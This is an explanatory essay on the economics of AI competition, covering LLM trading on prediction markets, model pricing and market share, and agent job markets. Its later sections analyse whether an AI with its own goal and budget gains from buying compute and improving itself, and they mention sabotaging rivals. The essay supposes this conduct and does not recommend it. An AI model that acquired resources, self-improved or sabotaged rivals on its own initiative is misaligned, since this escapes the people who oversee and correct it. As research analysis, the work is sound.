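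The proportion of bets won is also a poor measure of forecasting skill. A trader who wins 31 per cent of her bets makes money if the contracts cost 20 cents and loses heavily if they cost 50. Since the measure comes from the same trades as the losses, it cannot show whether generally better models earned more. Testing that would require a measure of ability independent of those trades, like the one Galanis used.

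Trading costs probably explain part of the losses. Zhang and colleagues mention gaps of 2 to 5 cents between buying and selling prices, and the models closed most of their positions before the event was decided, so they paid that gap. On Polymarket, a rival market where they could choose what to trade, the same models lost only 1.1 per cent on average in four weeks. They also traded much less there, and one did not trade at all.

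Luck could have greatly affected the results. The test version of Grok 4.20 was 15.5 per cent ahead on 6 February, after 17 days of correct predictions about the weather and financial markets. Five days later it lost 9 per cent in a few hours, when several related bets failed together. Between 71 and 97 per cent of each model's settled bets were on the weather, so the experiment mostly tested weather forecasting in a single winter.

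Zhang and colleagues also let four newer models trade with imaginary money for three days. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6 per cent on Polymarket and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10 per cent. Zhang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from so short a period.

### Who makes money on Polymarket

Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can follow every account, or wallet. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2027) examined 1.54 million wallets that traded in 2026, up to mid-October. About 69 per cent had lost money, and the most profitable 1 per cent made 89 per cent of all the gains.

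Such concentration does not prove that the winners are skilled. If most people bet $10 on fair coin tosses and a few bet $100,000, nearly all the gains will go to the few large bettors who guessed correctly. Bettors who get lucky early can also use their winnings to place larger bets later, a form of cumulative advantage. Some winners may simply react to news faster than others, as firms do in speed races.

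A better test of skill is whether the same wallets keep winning. Jia and Sun tracked the weekly results of about 1,100 wallets with good records. The odds of making a profit were 2.63 times as high for wallets that had made one the week before as for those that had not. That would mean, for example, a 64 per cent chance of a profit instead of a 40 per cent chance.

Part of this persistence came from wallets that had made neither a profit nor a loss, probably because many were inactive. Jia and Sun's model used past profit, trading activity and the size of gains or losses to distinguish profitable wallets from the rest. Given a random pair, one profitable and one not, it picked the profitable wallet 68 per cent of the time. Without the wallets that had broken even the week before, it did so only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

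The two researchers then built a system that copied successful wallets automatically. In simulated trading, it made 283 purchases and gained about $44, but a single bet on a cryptocurrency made $56, so the other trades lost money overall. With real money, it made 20 purchases of about $1 each and lost $3. In 13 of the 20, it paid more than the wallet it was copying, which means it earned less from the same forecast. The original trader's purchase may have raised the price, or others may have reacted first.

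### How long a record has to be

A contract bought at 50 cents gains or loses 50 cents, so even a good trader's results vary widely. Suppose her contracts are worth 5 cents more than she pays. After 100 independent bets of equal size, she still has about a one in six chance of having lost money. She needs about 400 bets before her average profit is likely to stand out clearly from luck, and about 2,500 if her advantage is only 2 cents. The models in Prediction Arena averaged 117 settled bets each, and many of these bets depended on the same weather.

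Related bets reveal less about a bettor's skill than the same number of independent bets. Ten bets on the temperature in different cities during one cold spell may be closer to one bet than to ten. Jia and Sun ran simulations of a test that treated such bets as independent. Depending on the conditions, between 12.5 and 39.4 per cent of the wallets it identified as skilled had merely been lucky. A test that allowed for the connections between bets reduced this to about half of 1 per cent.

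With so many traders, the top of a profit ranking will also include long winning streaks, whether or not the traders have any skill. If each of the 1.54 million wallets had made 20 fair bets at even odds, one or two would probably have won all 20.

The most striking AI trading record of 2026 belongs to a founder of Preseen, who used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, about 55,000 times his starting money. A trader making fair bets has at most a one in 55,000 chance of doing that well. But if a million people took such risks, we could expect up to 18 to succeed by luck, and the Hindustan Times describes this as only the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Preseen's record in the Cup is better evidence of skill, because nobody selected it from a list of big winners. Its bot came third in the spring but did not make the top five in the summer.

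## AI models competing for customers

Copying software costs almost nothing, so the best AI model could in principle serve every customer, as a television star can reach every viewer. But a company with a slightly weaker model can copy its own model just as cheaply and charge less.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, describe two opposite expectations for the AI market. Some people fear a winner-take-most market, in which the top few sellers receive most of the revenue. Others expect that capable models anyone can run will turn AI into a commodity that earns its sellers very little.

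### A lead worth one dollar

Suppose a million buyers each want one AI model, and each values the better of two models at $100 a year and the other at $99. Both models cost $10 a year per buyer to run. As with the two singers' albums, the threat of undercutting limits what the leader can charge. The rival could cut its price to $10, which would leave each buyer $89 better off, so the leader can charge at most $11. At that price the leader gets every buyer and makes a profit of $1 million a year, while the rival makes nothing.

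The leader's reward equals its lead times the size of the market. If the rival catches up, both companies' prices fall to $10 and neither makes a profit.

Running costs matter as much as quality. If the owner of the weaker model found a way to run it for $8, it could charge $9 and leave each buyer $90 better off. The owner of the better model could match that only by selling at cost, and so would make no profit.

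### When computing power runs short

A company can copy its model freely, but it needs chips to run each copy. Suppose the better model's owner has enough chips for 600,000 buyers and its rival has enough for the other 400,000. Neither can take customers from the other, so the better model's owner can charge the full $100 and its rival can charge the full $99. The table compares this shortage with the earlier cases.

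| Situation | Profit on the better model | Profit on the weaker model | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company can serve everyone | $1 million | 0 | $89 million |
| The rival catches up | 0 | 0 | $90 million |
| The weaker model costs only $8 to run | 0 | $1 million | $90 million |
| Chips are short | $54 million | $35.6 million | 0 |

In the last row, both companies are very profitable, but the better model earns only $1 more per buyer than the weaker one. The rest of the profit is due to the shortage. If the companies rent their chips, the chips' owners can take much of it by raising the rent.

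Anthropic ran short of computing power in the spring of 2026. According to Mint's *The AI price war is heating up*, demand for Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, was so strong that the service often failed. OpenAI then reduced Anthropic's lead over the summer with a range of models, including cheaper ones.

### Seven weeks in front

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that since another model overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. In the first example, a seven-week lead would earn about $135,000 instead of $1 million.

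Leads have also been small. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place with 161 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, according to ProPakistani. But a company can stay in first place longer than any one of its models if it replaces its top model with a better one.

Customers switch between AI models quickly. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied usage on Microsoft's Azure and on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. In December 2025 the ten most popular models on OpenRouter accounted for about 60 per cent of use, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The same ten accounted for about 30 per cent in September, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point that year.

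Companies that want to catch up don't always have to develop their own model, because some developers publish open-weight models that anyone with enough chips can run. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January.

The price of a given level of ability falls steeply as rivals catch up. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. But the average price customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025, because they moved to better models. Developers of closed models seldom cut the price of an existing model, and often charged the same for its successor. OpenAI raised its prices by up to 92 per cent with GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic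 overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*. This is roughly what we would expect from the example, since a company can charge only for what its rivals don't offer.

### Why customers pay so much more for closed models

The example is less accurate about how much more customers pay for a better model. In the example, the leader charges 10 per cent more than its rival, but Demirer and colleagues found that closed models cost about ten times as much as open-weight models with similar test scores. Despite their lower prices, open-weight models' share of tokens on OpenRouter peaked at about 45 per cent in August 2025 and was back to 25 per cent by December.

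One reason may be that even an expensive model costs little compared with the work it does. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) lists OpenRouter's prices in June 2026. GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, while GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $1.20 and $4.10. A job that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $8.00 with GPT-5.5 and $1.61 with GLM-5.2. If a programmer's time costs $100 an hour, the $6.39 difference pays for less than four minutes of it, so the more expensive model is the better buy if it saves her five minutes of corrections.

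Test scores may also miss qualities that customers care about. Demirer and colleagues found that scores alone explained only about a tenth of the variation in prices. On average, a model that scored one point higher had a price about 4 per cent higher, so a one-point difference corresponded to more dollars near the top of the scale than near the bottom. They warn that a point may not represent the same improvement at every level, a difficulty economists also face in measuring managerial talent.

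Companies that host the same open-weight model do not all charge the same price, although in theory the cheapest should get every customer. Demirer and colleagues estimate that cutting a host's price by 10 per cent increased its use by only a little over 10 per cent. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, and some customers may not look for the lowest price.

*State of AI* (2026) found an even weaker relationship, in which a 10 per cent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. But that figure compares different models, and cheaper models are often less capable, so it doesn't reliably predict what would happen if one company cut its price.

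Several companies can also earn a profit at once because customers want different things. Suppose half of the million buyers are programmers, who value one model at $100 and the other at $95. The other half are translators, whose valuations are reversed. Each model costs $10 per customer to run, and the owners can set separate prices for the two groups. Each owner can then charge $15 to the group that prefers its model and earn $2.5 million, although neither model is better overall.

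Demirer and colleagues found that no model led in every kind of use. Programmers chose models close to the best, while people who wanted translation or role-play mostly used much weaker ones. In December 2025, about nine-tenths of tokens came from models that scored 0.6 or less on a general index of ability, when the best model scored above 0.7.

### Who has the customers

Market share estimates depend on whose spending they count. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 large companies and estimated that OpenAI received about 56 per cent of their spending on models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in its November report *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* that Anthropic's share of what businesses spend on direct access to models rose from 40 to 55 per cent in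 a year. OpenAI's share rose from 27 to 31 per cent, and Google's fell from 21 to 9.

Payment records show a closer contest. In October 2026, 44.8 per cent of customers of Ramp, a business payments company, paid Anthropic and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI, Ramp's economist reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). The two companies' leading models took 69.5 per cent of spending. Ramp's customers are mostly American, and its adoption figures count a firm that spends $20 the same as one that spends $20 million.

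OpenRouter examined some 120,000 companies that use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools. Mint reports that Anthropic received three-quarters of these companies' spending on the two at the start of 2026, but only about half in September. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic had also been strict about discounts, which gave OpenAI a chance to be more flexible.

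Two companies receive most of the money in this market, but neither has held a secure lead. Menlo Ventures estimates that open-weight models account for 19 per cent of use but 4 per cent of spending. If both figures cover the same market, customers pay closed developers five or six times as much for the same amount of use.

In Andreessen Horowitz's survey, 81 per cent of companies used three or more families of models, and Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that apps often use several models at once. But Demirer and colleagues report that most firms with more than one model still gave one of them over 90 per cent of their work. A slightly better model can therefore win nearly all of one customer's business without winning most of the market, because other customers prefer other models.

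### Revenue and index points

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested in August 2026 that AI revenue grows about tenfold for every 15 points gained on Epoch's index. The best models have gained about 15 points a year, and Anthropic's growth fits this well. Its revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, about 12 times as much as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.24 billion, about 13 times as much as in the same period of 2025, though this figure is unaudited.

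Revenue also grows because more companies adopt AI and find new uses for it. Menlo Ventures estimates that total business spending on AI rose 5.4-fold in the year to September 2026. A company that only kept its share of that market would have had 5.4 times as much revenue. Better models caused some of this growth too, so it is hard to separate their effect from that of wider adoption.

Comparing AI companies at one date removes the effect of market growth. If the tenfold rule held between them, a one-point lead would bring 17 per cent more revenue, and an eight-point lead 3.4 times as much. In January, Anthropic received three times as much revenue as OpenAI from the companies in OpenRouter's analysis. Under the rule, that would have required a lead of about seven points, but Anthropic had not led the index since 2024. It took a one-point lead in June, and by September the two companies'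 revenues from these customers were about equal.

Other rankings don't match revenue either. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third on its index of model ability. Google ranked below Meta but received 9 per cent of spending, while Menlo Ventures' figures leave at most 5 per cent for Meta and everyone else outside the top three sellers. Anthropic received about 14 times as much as all open-weight models combined, far more than one would expect from an eight-point lead.

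These comparisons suggest that the tenfold rule mostly describes the growth of the whole market, and that a company's share also depends on its products, prices and how many customers it can serve. They cover too few companies to establish what an index point is worth.

### Agents competing for jobs

Companies may soon hire AI agents for individual jobs, as they now hire freelancers. A freelancer with an excellent reputation has to turn work away when she is busy, but an agent's owner can run more copies of it. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates such a market. Agents bid for jobs or spend time training, and clients choose among them by price and public rating.

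The first experiment used 100 simple agents that acted at random. When agents could do many jobs at once and all jobs needed the same skill, one agent could dominate the market. Inequality was lower when there were more types of job, because an agent's rating in one type did not help it win jobs of another type. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same share and close to 1 when one agent gets everything, fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64 types.

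A later experiment had eight AI models and two simple programs compete in a market. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B took 15.0 per cent of the market and GPT-5 took 14.2 per cent. No agent could have gained a monopoly, because each could do at most three of the 16 jobs offered each round, or 19 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B did well by charging little. Its average winning bid was 55 per cent of the client's budget, compared with 74 per cent for GPT-5, and it earned only about 3 per cent more in total than GPT-5.

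When agents could see the previous round's winning prices, they undercut one another and trained less. They trained more when their pay depended on the quality of their work. A client who pays a fixed fee to the cheapest bidder may therefore save money at first but end up with worse agents later.

Reputation can also magnify a difference in quality when price plays no part. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026), ten simulated users put factual questions to competing models and came to prefer the models that had answered correctly. Qwen3 scored 60 on a test of these questions, about 1.4 times the score of its nearest rival, Kimi K2.5, which scored 43. Qwen3 received 52 per cent of the users' questions, about 3.5 times Kimi's share of 15 per cent.

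Arriving early also helped. In the second half of the simulation, Qwen3 received 58 per cent of the questions when it had been there from the start, but only 36 per cent when it had just arrived. Kim and colleagues conclude that newcomers struggle in a concentrated market. Their other example supports this only weakly, since DeepSeek V3.2 arrived when Qwen3 was dominant and still took 12 per cent of the questions, close to the 13 per cent that its test score would justify. The simulation had only ten users, so chance could explain much of the result.

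### Cheaper entry

AI also makes it cheaper to create products that compete with existing ones. Catovic (2026) argues in *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* that this will leave most creators with less, because customers' attention does not grow with the number of products. Suppose an app market is worth $100 million a year and building an app costs $1 million. If all apps are equally good, new ones appear until there are 100, and each earns just enough to cover its cost. If AI reduces the cost to $10,000, new apps appear until there are 10,000, and each earns $10,000, which again just covers its cost.

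Catovic then allows for differences in quality and for customers who follow the crowd. In his model, an app attracts new attention in proportion to

x^a · Q,

where x is the attention it already has, Q depends on its quality, and a measures how strongly customers follow the crowd. When a is below 1, attention settles down once each app's share of new attention equals its share of existing attention. This happens when x is proportional to

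Q^(1/(1−a)).

As a approaches 1, a small advantage in quality (Q) leads to a much larger advantage in attention, and the effect is as steep as it is for a performer who can reach more people at little extra cost. When a is 0.98, an app whose Q is 5 per cent higher than another's gets about 11 times as much attention. When a reaches 1, the best app eventually gets all the attention.

Catovic concludes that cheap entry will make markets more concentrated. But in this formula, the ratio between two apps doesn't depend on how many competitors they have, so cheaper entry alone does not widen it. Entry makes the market as a whole look more unequal if most new apps are worse than the old ones.

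Catovic describes the paper as mainly a synthesis of existing theories. He cites figures showing that the top 1 per cent of publishers that earn money on Apple's American App Store receive about 94 per cent of the revenue. These figures don't establish whether cheaper programming caused this concentration.

The cost of entering the AI industry varies widely by stage. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies hosting models on OpenRouter in late 2024 and 90 a year later. Nearly all the newcomers hosted open-weight models. The number of companies developing closed models stayed at ten from April to December 2025.

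### Who keeps the gain

In the first example, buyers receive $89 million of the $90 million that the better model creates, and its owner receives $1 million. If those buyers are businesses, competition may force them to pass their share on to their own customers. Suppose two agencies each spend $100 to translate a document, and a model reduces the cost to $11. If only one agency has the model, it can still charge almost $100 and keep nearly all of the $89 saving. If both have it, competition pushes the price down to about $11, and their customers get the saving.

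*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes demand for AI agents that act for people as derived demand, meaning that people want an agent for what it can get them. A user should therefore pay extra for a better agent only up to the value it adds to her results, which may be small if everyone she deals with has a better agent too.

AI could make sellers compete more or less with each other. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) says that shopping agents could make sellers compete harder because they could search more easily than people. But it also cites experiments in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If that happened widely, sellers would keep gains that would otherwise go to their customers.

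So far, much of what customers pay for AI models is spent on computing. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, in the first nine months of 2026. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, more than half of its revenue, though this covers more than the cost of serving current customers. Part of the remaining revenue goes to its researchers.

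Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when its revenue was $16.96 billion. These figures are also unaudited. Its reported net loss for the first nine months of the year was about $104 billion, mostly from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar liabilities.

Anthropic's shareholders may do very well if its revenue keeps growing faster than its costs. But the company has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and would presumably owe much of that even if a rival took its customers.

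## Whether a competing AI gains more from each further improvement in its thinking

In the markets described so far, people decide how much to pay for a better AI. An AI with its own goal and control of its own budget would face the same decision. It could spend its winnings on more computing power or on improving its own program, then compete again. If small advantages bring large rewards, such an AI might seem to have reason to keep improving forever.

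### The argument and its sources

The argument has three premises:

1. The AI has a goal that it can serve better with more money or other resources.
2. It gets those resources by competing where a small advantage brings a large reward.
3. More thinking still gives it an advantage, however small.

The conclusion is that an AI keeps gaining from further thinking, even when it adds little to raw performance. This argument is a reconstruction, since writers on advanced AI have defended the first premise and economists have studied the second, mostly without reference to each other. The premises also leave out the resources that thinking requires. An improvement is worthwhile only if it adds more to the expected reward than the value of the resources used to achieve it, and a large prize does not guarantee that.

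The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) offers support for the first premise in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, and that agents with very different final goals would still pursue some of the same intermediate ones. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) counts becoming smarter as one of these intermediate goals. An AI built to fill space with happy people and one built to fill it with giant cheesecakes would both need energy and matter, and both would do better if they could solve harder problems. Yudkowsky thinks a skilled designer could make an AI that does not try to improve as fast as possible, though he expects this to be difficult.

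Yudkowsky comes closest to the second premise when he discusses human evolution. Small gains in intelligence may have brought early humans outsized gains in reproduction, for instance because everyone preferred the cleverest mates. Natural selection could then have kept improving the brain even as each change improved thinking less and less. The reconstructed argument relies on the same mechanism, but Yudkowsky denies that it would apply to a self-improving AI. He writes that an AI working on how proteins fold gets no outsized reward for being slightly better. However, his example is an AI solving a scientific problem, not one competing for money.

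### Motive and ability

Yudkowsky expects large returns to better thinking for a reason unrelated to prizes. A smarter AI is also better at designing AI, so one improvement can lead to the next. He compares this to a nuclear pile, where the growth of the reaction depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. In the first working pile, in 1942, the number was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If the number had stayed slightly below 1, the reaction would have levelled off. For an AI, the corresponding number is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

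Steep prizes give an AI a stronger motive to improve, but they do not make improvement easier. They can speed up improvement only if the AI can spend its winnings on better thinking.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that the chain of improvements would get far. He argues that there is too little support for the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. According to a *Summary* of the paper, he disagrees with Bostrom about "recalcitrance", Bostrom's word for the difficulty of making a system more intelligent. Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance might fall rapidly as a system grows more powerful, and cited past progress in computer hardware and software. Thorstad answers that better hardware has brought smaller and smaller gains in intelligence over the last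 fifty years, so recalcitrance seems to have been rising.

Thorstad's answer is strongest for hardware, but Yudkowsky expects most of the gains to come from better programs, and chess gives some evidence for this. By Yudkowsky's figures, the program Deep Rybka 3 played far better than Garry Kasparov while using about a quarter of the computing power of Deep Blue, which had been roughly Kasparov's equal. Someone who makes the argument about prizes can still accept everything Thorstad says about shrinking gains, because the third premise needs only a small advantage. The two sides would then disagree about how much that advantage is worth.

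### From computing power to victories

Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A lead of D points gives the stronger player odds of 10^(D/400) to 1, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. According to Yudkowsky, multiplying a chess program's computing power by a given factor adds about the same number of points each time.

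If each tenfold increase adds s points, a player with C times its rival's computing power leads by s · log₁₀ C points. Its odds of winning are therefore

C^(s/400),

which is the contest function from the speed races, with r equal to s/400.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured s for Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own two sides of a board. He trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and had them play one another. Over the middle range of computing power, a tenfold increase added about 500 points. He reports that a player with twice its opponent's computing power won roughly two-thirds of the time. Two-thirds corresponds to r = 1, when the chance of winning is simply

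C / (C + 1).

If the slope is 500 points, r is 1.25 and the chance of winning is 70 per cent, so the simple formula slightly understates the advantage.

The formula also describes a lottery in which each player draws one random number for every unit of computing power and the highest number wins. A player with C units against a rival's one draws C of the C + 1 numbers, so its chance of winning is C/(C + 1). Jones wondered whether choosing strategies in Hex might work in the same way, but he called the match "serendipity" on the evidence he had.

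Whether returns fall depends on what one measures. When r is 1, every tenfold increase in computing power adds 400 rating points and multiplies the odds of winning by ten. The chance of winning goes from 50 to 91 per cent with the first tenfold increase and from 91 to 99 per cent with the second. The odds rise in proportion to computing power, but steady gains in rating take exponentially more of it, which is a common reason for expecting self-improvement to stall. For a contestant who wants the prize, the relevant measure is the chance of winning, and in a single match each extra unit of computing power adds less to that chance than the one before, from the start.

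### Seven matches in a row

Returns can rise when a contestant has to win several times to collect the prize. In a knockout with 128 players, the champion wins seven matches. If every rival has one unit of computing power and the AI has C, its chance of taking the title is

(C / (C + 1))⁷.

The table compares this with a single match. The "gain" columns show how fast each chance is rising at that point, in percentage points per extra unit.

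| AI's computing power (C) | Wins one match | Gain | Wins the title | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25.0 | 0.8% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 67% | 11.1 | 5.9% | 6.8 |
| 3 | 75% | 6.3 | 13.3% | 7.8 |
| 4 | 80% | 4.0 | 21.0% | 7.3 |
| 8 | 89% | 1.2 | 43.8% | 4.3 |
| 16 | 94% | 0.3 | 65.4% | 1.7 |

Suppose an AI must win seven matches to win a tournament. Each equal addition of computing power raises its chance of winning the tournament by more than the last until it has three times its rivals' computing power, and by less after that. At first, a better chance in one match helps little because the AI will probably lose another. It helps more as the AI becomes likely to win the other six. Eventually the AI wins nearly every match and has little left to improve.

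With n rounds, the turning point comes at

C = (n − 1) / 2.

A three-round knockout therefore has rising returns only up to C = 1, and an eleven-round one up to C = 5. The AI's chance of the title when returns start to fall hardly depends on the number of rounds. It is 12.5 per cent with three rounds, 13.3 with seven, and never more than 13.6. In this model, a contestant with more than about a one in seven chance of the title faces falling returns. With the steeper slope that Jones measured, returns in a seven-round knockout rise up to C = 2.7, where the AI's chance is 17 per cent.

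The rising returns here depend on the knockout format. Suppose that all 128 players instead enter one lottery for the same prize, in which the highest number takes the title. The AI's chance is then C/(C + 127), which is 2.3 per cent at C = 3 and 11 per cent at C = 16, and each extra unit of C adds less than the one before.

Hex also has a ceiling, which is perfect play. On every board size, Jones found that the weakest programs gained nothing from a little more computing, the middle ones gained steadily, and the best reached the ceiling. On the 9×9 board, training to perfect play took under three hours on a single graphics card. Each step up in board size multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by seven, so a program that had reached the ceiling on one board could still improve on a larger one. Bargaining and forecasting have ceilings too, since an agent cannot win more than the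 whole gain from a trade or correct more than the market's whole error.

### How much computing power to buy

Suppose the title is worth $1 million, the other places pay nothing, and a unit of computing power costs $50,000. With one unit, the AI wins $8,000 on average, for an average net loss of $42,000. With three units, it loses about $17,000 on average. It makes an average profit of $10,000 with four units, and its largest average profit, about $43,000, with seven. With sixteen units, it wins almost two times in three but loses about $146,000 on average, because the computing power costs $800,000.

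Rising returns therefore lead to a jump in spending rather than endless growth. If computing costs more than about $57,000 a unit, the AI should buy none and stay out of the contest. Just below that price, its best choice is to buy about six units at once. A small change in the price of computing, or in the size of the prize, could make an AI that had seemed uninterested in a contest suddenly spend heavily on it.

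Suppose the AI spends all its winnings on computing for the next contest, and each contest uses up the computing it bought. If it always wins the average amount, an AI that starts with three units can buy only 2.7 for the next contest, and fewer each time after that. An AI that starts with four units can buy 4.2, then more each time, until it reaches between ten and eleven units, where its average winnings just cover the cost of its computing.

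Yudkowsky predicts a similar split among self-improving minds, which would either get stuck early or break through and keep accelerating. In the contest, however, growth soon stops after a breakthrough, because the prize stays the same size however well the AI thinks. To keep growing, the AI would have to enter more contests or ones with larger prizes. Individual results also vary widely around the averages because of luck. An AI with four units loses the knockout 79 per cent of the time and would then have nothing left to spend, so it would need savings, or enough contests at once for wins and losses to even out.

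To be worthwhile, competing must also earn the AI more than other uses of its computing power. Yudkowsky points out that when gains can be reinvested, an investment that grows by 0.1% every hour is far better than one that returns a hundredfold in a year. The hourly investment would grow about 6,300-fold over the year if it kept up that rate. An AI that found such improvements in its own code would have little reason to spend its time on knockout tournaments. If it found none, it might do better to compete and save its winnings.

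### When rivals improve too

Everything so far assumes that the rivals do not improve. Suppose the AI has bought seven units, which give it a 39 per cent chance of the title, and every rival then moves from one unit to four. The AI's chance falls to 4 per cent. To get back to 39 per cent it needs 28 units, which would cost $1.4 million at the old price. That is more than the title is worth, so the AI would do better to drop out.

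If the price of computing also fell to a quarter of its earlier level, the 28 units would cost $350,000, as the seven did before. Buying the extra 21 units would then be well worth the money, because the AI's chance of winning would be 35 percentage points higher than if it stayed at seven. But the purchase would only return the AI to the position it had before its rivals improved. Further thinking can therefore remain worth buying for as long as the contest lasts, even though it makes no contestant richer.

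How long an AI can stay ahead depends on whether its improvements spread. Yudkowsky argues that knowledge crosses borders, which keeps the country with the most knowledge from pulling further and further ahead. When he wrote, China was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia by 3, because China could easily import what others had already discovered. The ancestors of humans did leave chimpanzees behind, because their useful genes could not spread to another species.

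He describes two extremes for AI. In one, the leading systems are so different and so secret that none can use another's improvements, and a lead of seven days could grow until nobody can catch up. In the other, many similar systems exchange improvements freely, and none gets far ahead. The AI market has so far looked more like the second extreme. The top system has typically led by seven weeks, and open-weight models have been about four months behind. But people at competing companies still direct most of the work of improving AI, so these figures may not apply to systems that improve themselves.

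A leader whose rivals cannot catch up has less and less to gain from the contest itself. Going from 16 units to 32 raises its chance of winning the title from 65 to 81 per cent, but going from 32 to 64 raises it only to 90. In some markets, a larger lead also earns more money. The owner of the best AI model can charge a little more for each further improvement, but the fastest trading firm gains nothing from getting faster.

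### What the money is for

An AI that can use money may still gain less from each further million. Suppose it measures success by the square root of its wealth. A prize of $1 million is then worth about eight times as much to it when it has $1 million as when it has $100 million. But the AI pays for its computing out of the same wealth, so the cost also matters less to it as it grows richer. Growing richer mainly makes it mind the risk less. At the earlier prices for the seven-round knockout, an AI with $1 million does best to stay out, because the risk of losing its stake outweighs the chance of the prize. An AI with $100 million does best to buy seven units, just as it would if it cared only about its average profit. Gaining less from each further million can therefore keep a poorer AI out of a contest, but it hardly deters a rich one from entering a contest of the same size.

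Yudkowsky's cheesecake maker can make twice as many cheesecakes from twice as much matter. For an AI with a goal like that, each extra dollar is as useful as the last until the matter runs out. An AI whose task is to pay for one building needs no more money once it has enough, but it may have good reason to gamble while it is still short.

Many goals don't depend on rank. How well an AI finds tumours in scans or checks mathematical proofs doesn't depend on how well other AIs do. Better thinking can still bring rising returns in such work, even without prizes for rank. For example, slightly higher accuracy per step can allow a much longer task. Such an AI has a reason to care about rank only if it must compete for the money or computing power it needs.

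### Customers who run out of money

The second premise also depends on the assumption that a more capable AI will receive more from others. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an economy where this fails. In its model, people and AI agents buy from one another with a fixed stock of money. Each agent spends a fixed share of its money on each seller, including itself, and gets a fixed benefit per dollar from each. It chooses these shares to maximise its average benefit in the very long run.

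Consider two agents, A and B, and suppose that B spends all its money on A's products. A gets one unit of benefit from each dollar it spends on its own products, which amounts to doing the work itself, and 1.5 from each dollar it spends on B's. If A buys only from B, each of them holds half the money on average, and A's benefit is half of 1.5, or 0.75. If A buys only from itself, all the money ends up with A, and its benefit is 1. So A refuses to buy the better product. In general, if B spends a share q of its money on A's products, A gains by buying from B only when B's product is better than A's own by a factor of at least

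1 + 1/q.

Since q cannot exceed 1, this factor is at least 2. Cai and colleagues prove that the two agents trade in equilibrium only if trading at least doubles each agent's benefit per dollar. Even then, they may settle on trading fully, partly or not at all. Trading fully gives them the largest total benefit.

The paper's title comes from a case with four agents, two powerful and two weaker, in which every buyer gets more per dollar from either powerful agent than from either weaker one. The powerful agents therefore have no reason to buy from the weaker ones, so a weaker agent that kept buying from them would eventually run out of money. Cai and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the two groups do not trade with each other, which makes the powerful agents of no use to the weaker ones. A powerful agent that became even more capable would earn no more from them.

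The result depends heavily on the fixed benefit per dollar. In an ordinary market, weaker agents who could not sell their work would cut their prices until even a powerful agent found some of it worth buying, and trade could continue. Cai and colleagues also leave out growth in the money supply. Their model has no prizes for rank and no way for an agent to spend money on better thinking, so it cannot settle whether such spending has rising returns. In the model, an AI that sells to others can keep profiting from improvement only if its customers can earn back what they pay.

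### Sabotage and gambling

Even where rank brings large rewards, a competitor can rise by sabotaging rivals as well as by thinking better. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) defines sabotage as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's chance of winning, and finds examples in sport, war, promotions and political campaigns. In Lazear and Rosen's two-player contest, the result depends only on the gap between the contestants' performances. Worsening the rival's performance therefore helps exactly as much as improving one's own by the same amount, and a larger difference between the prizes raises the reward for both equally.

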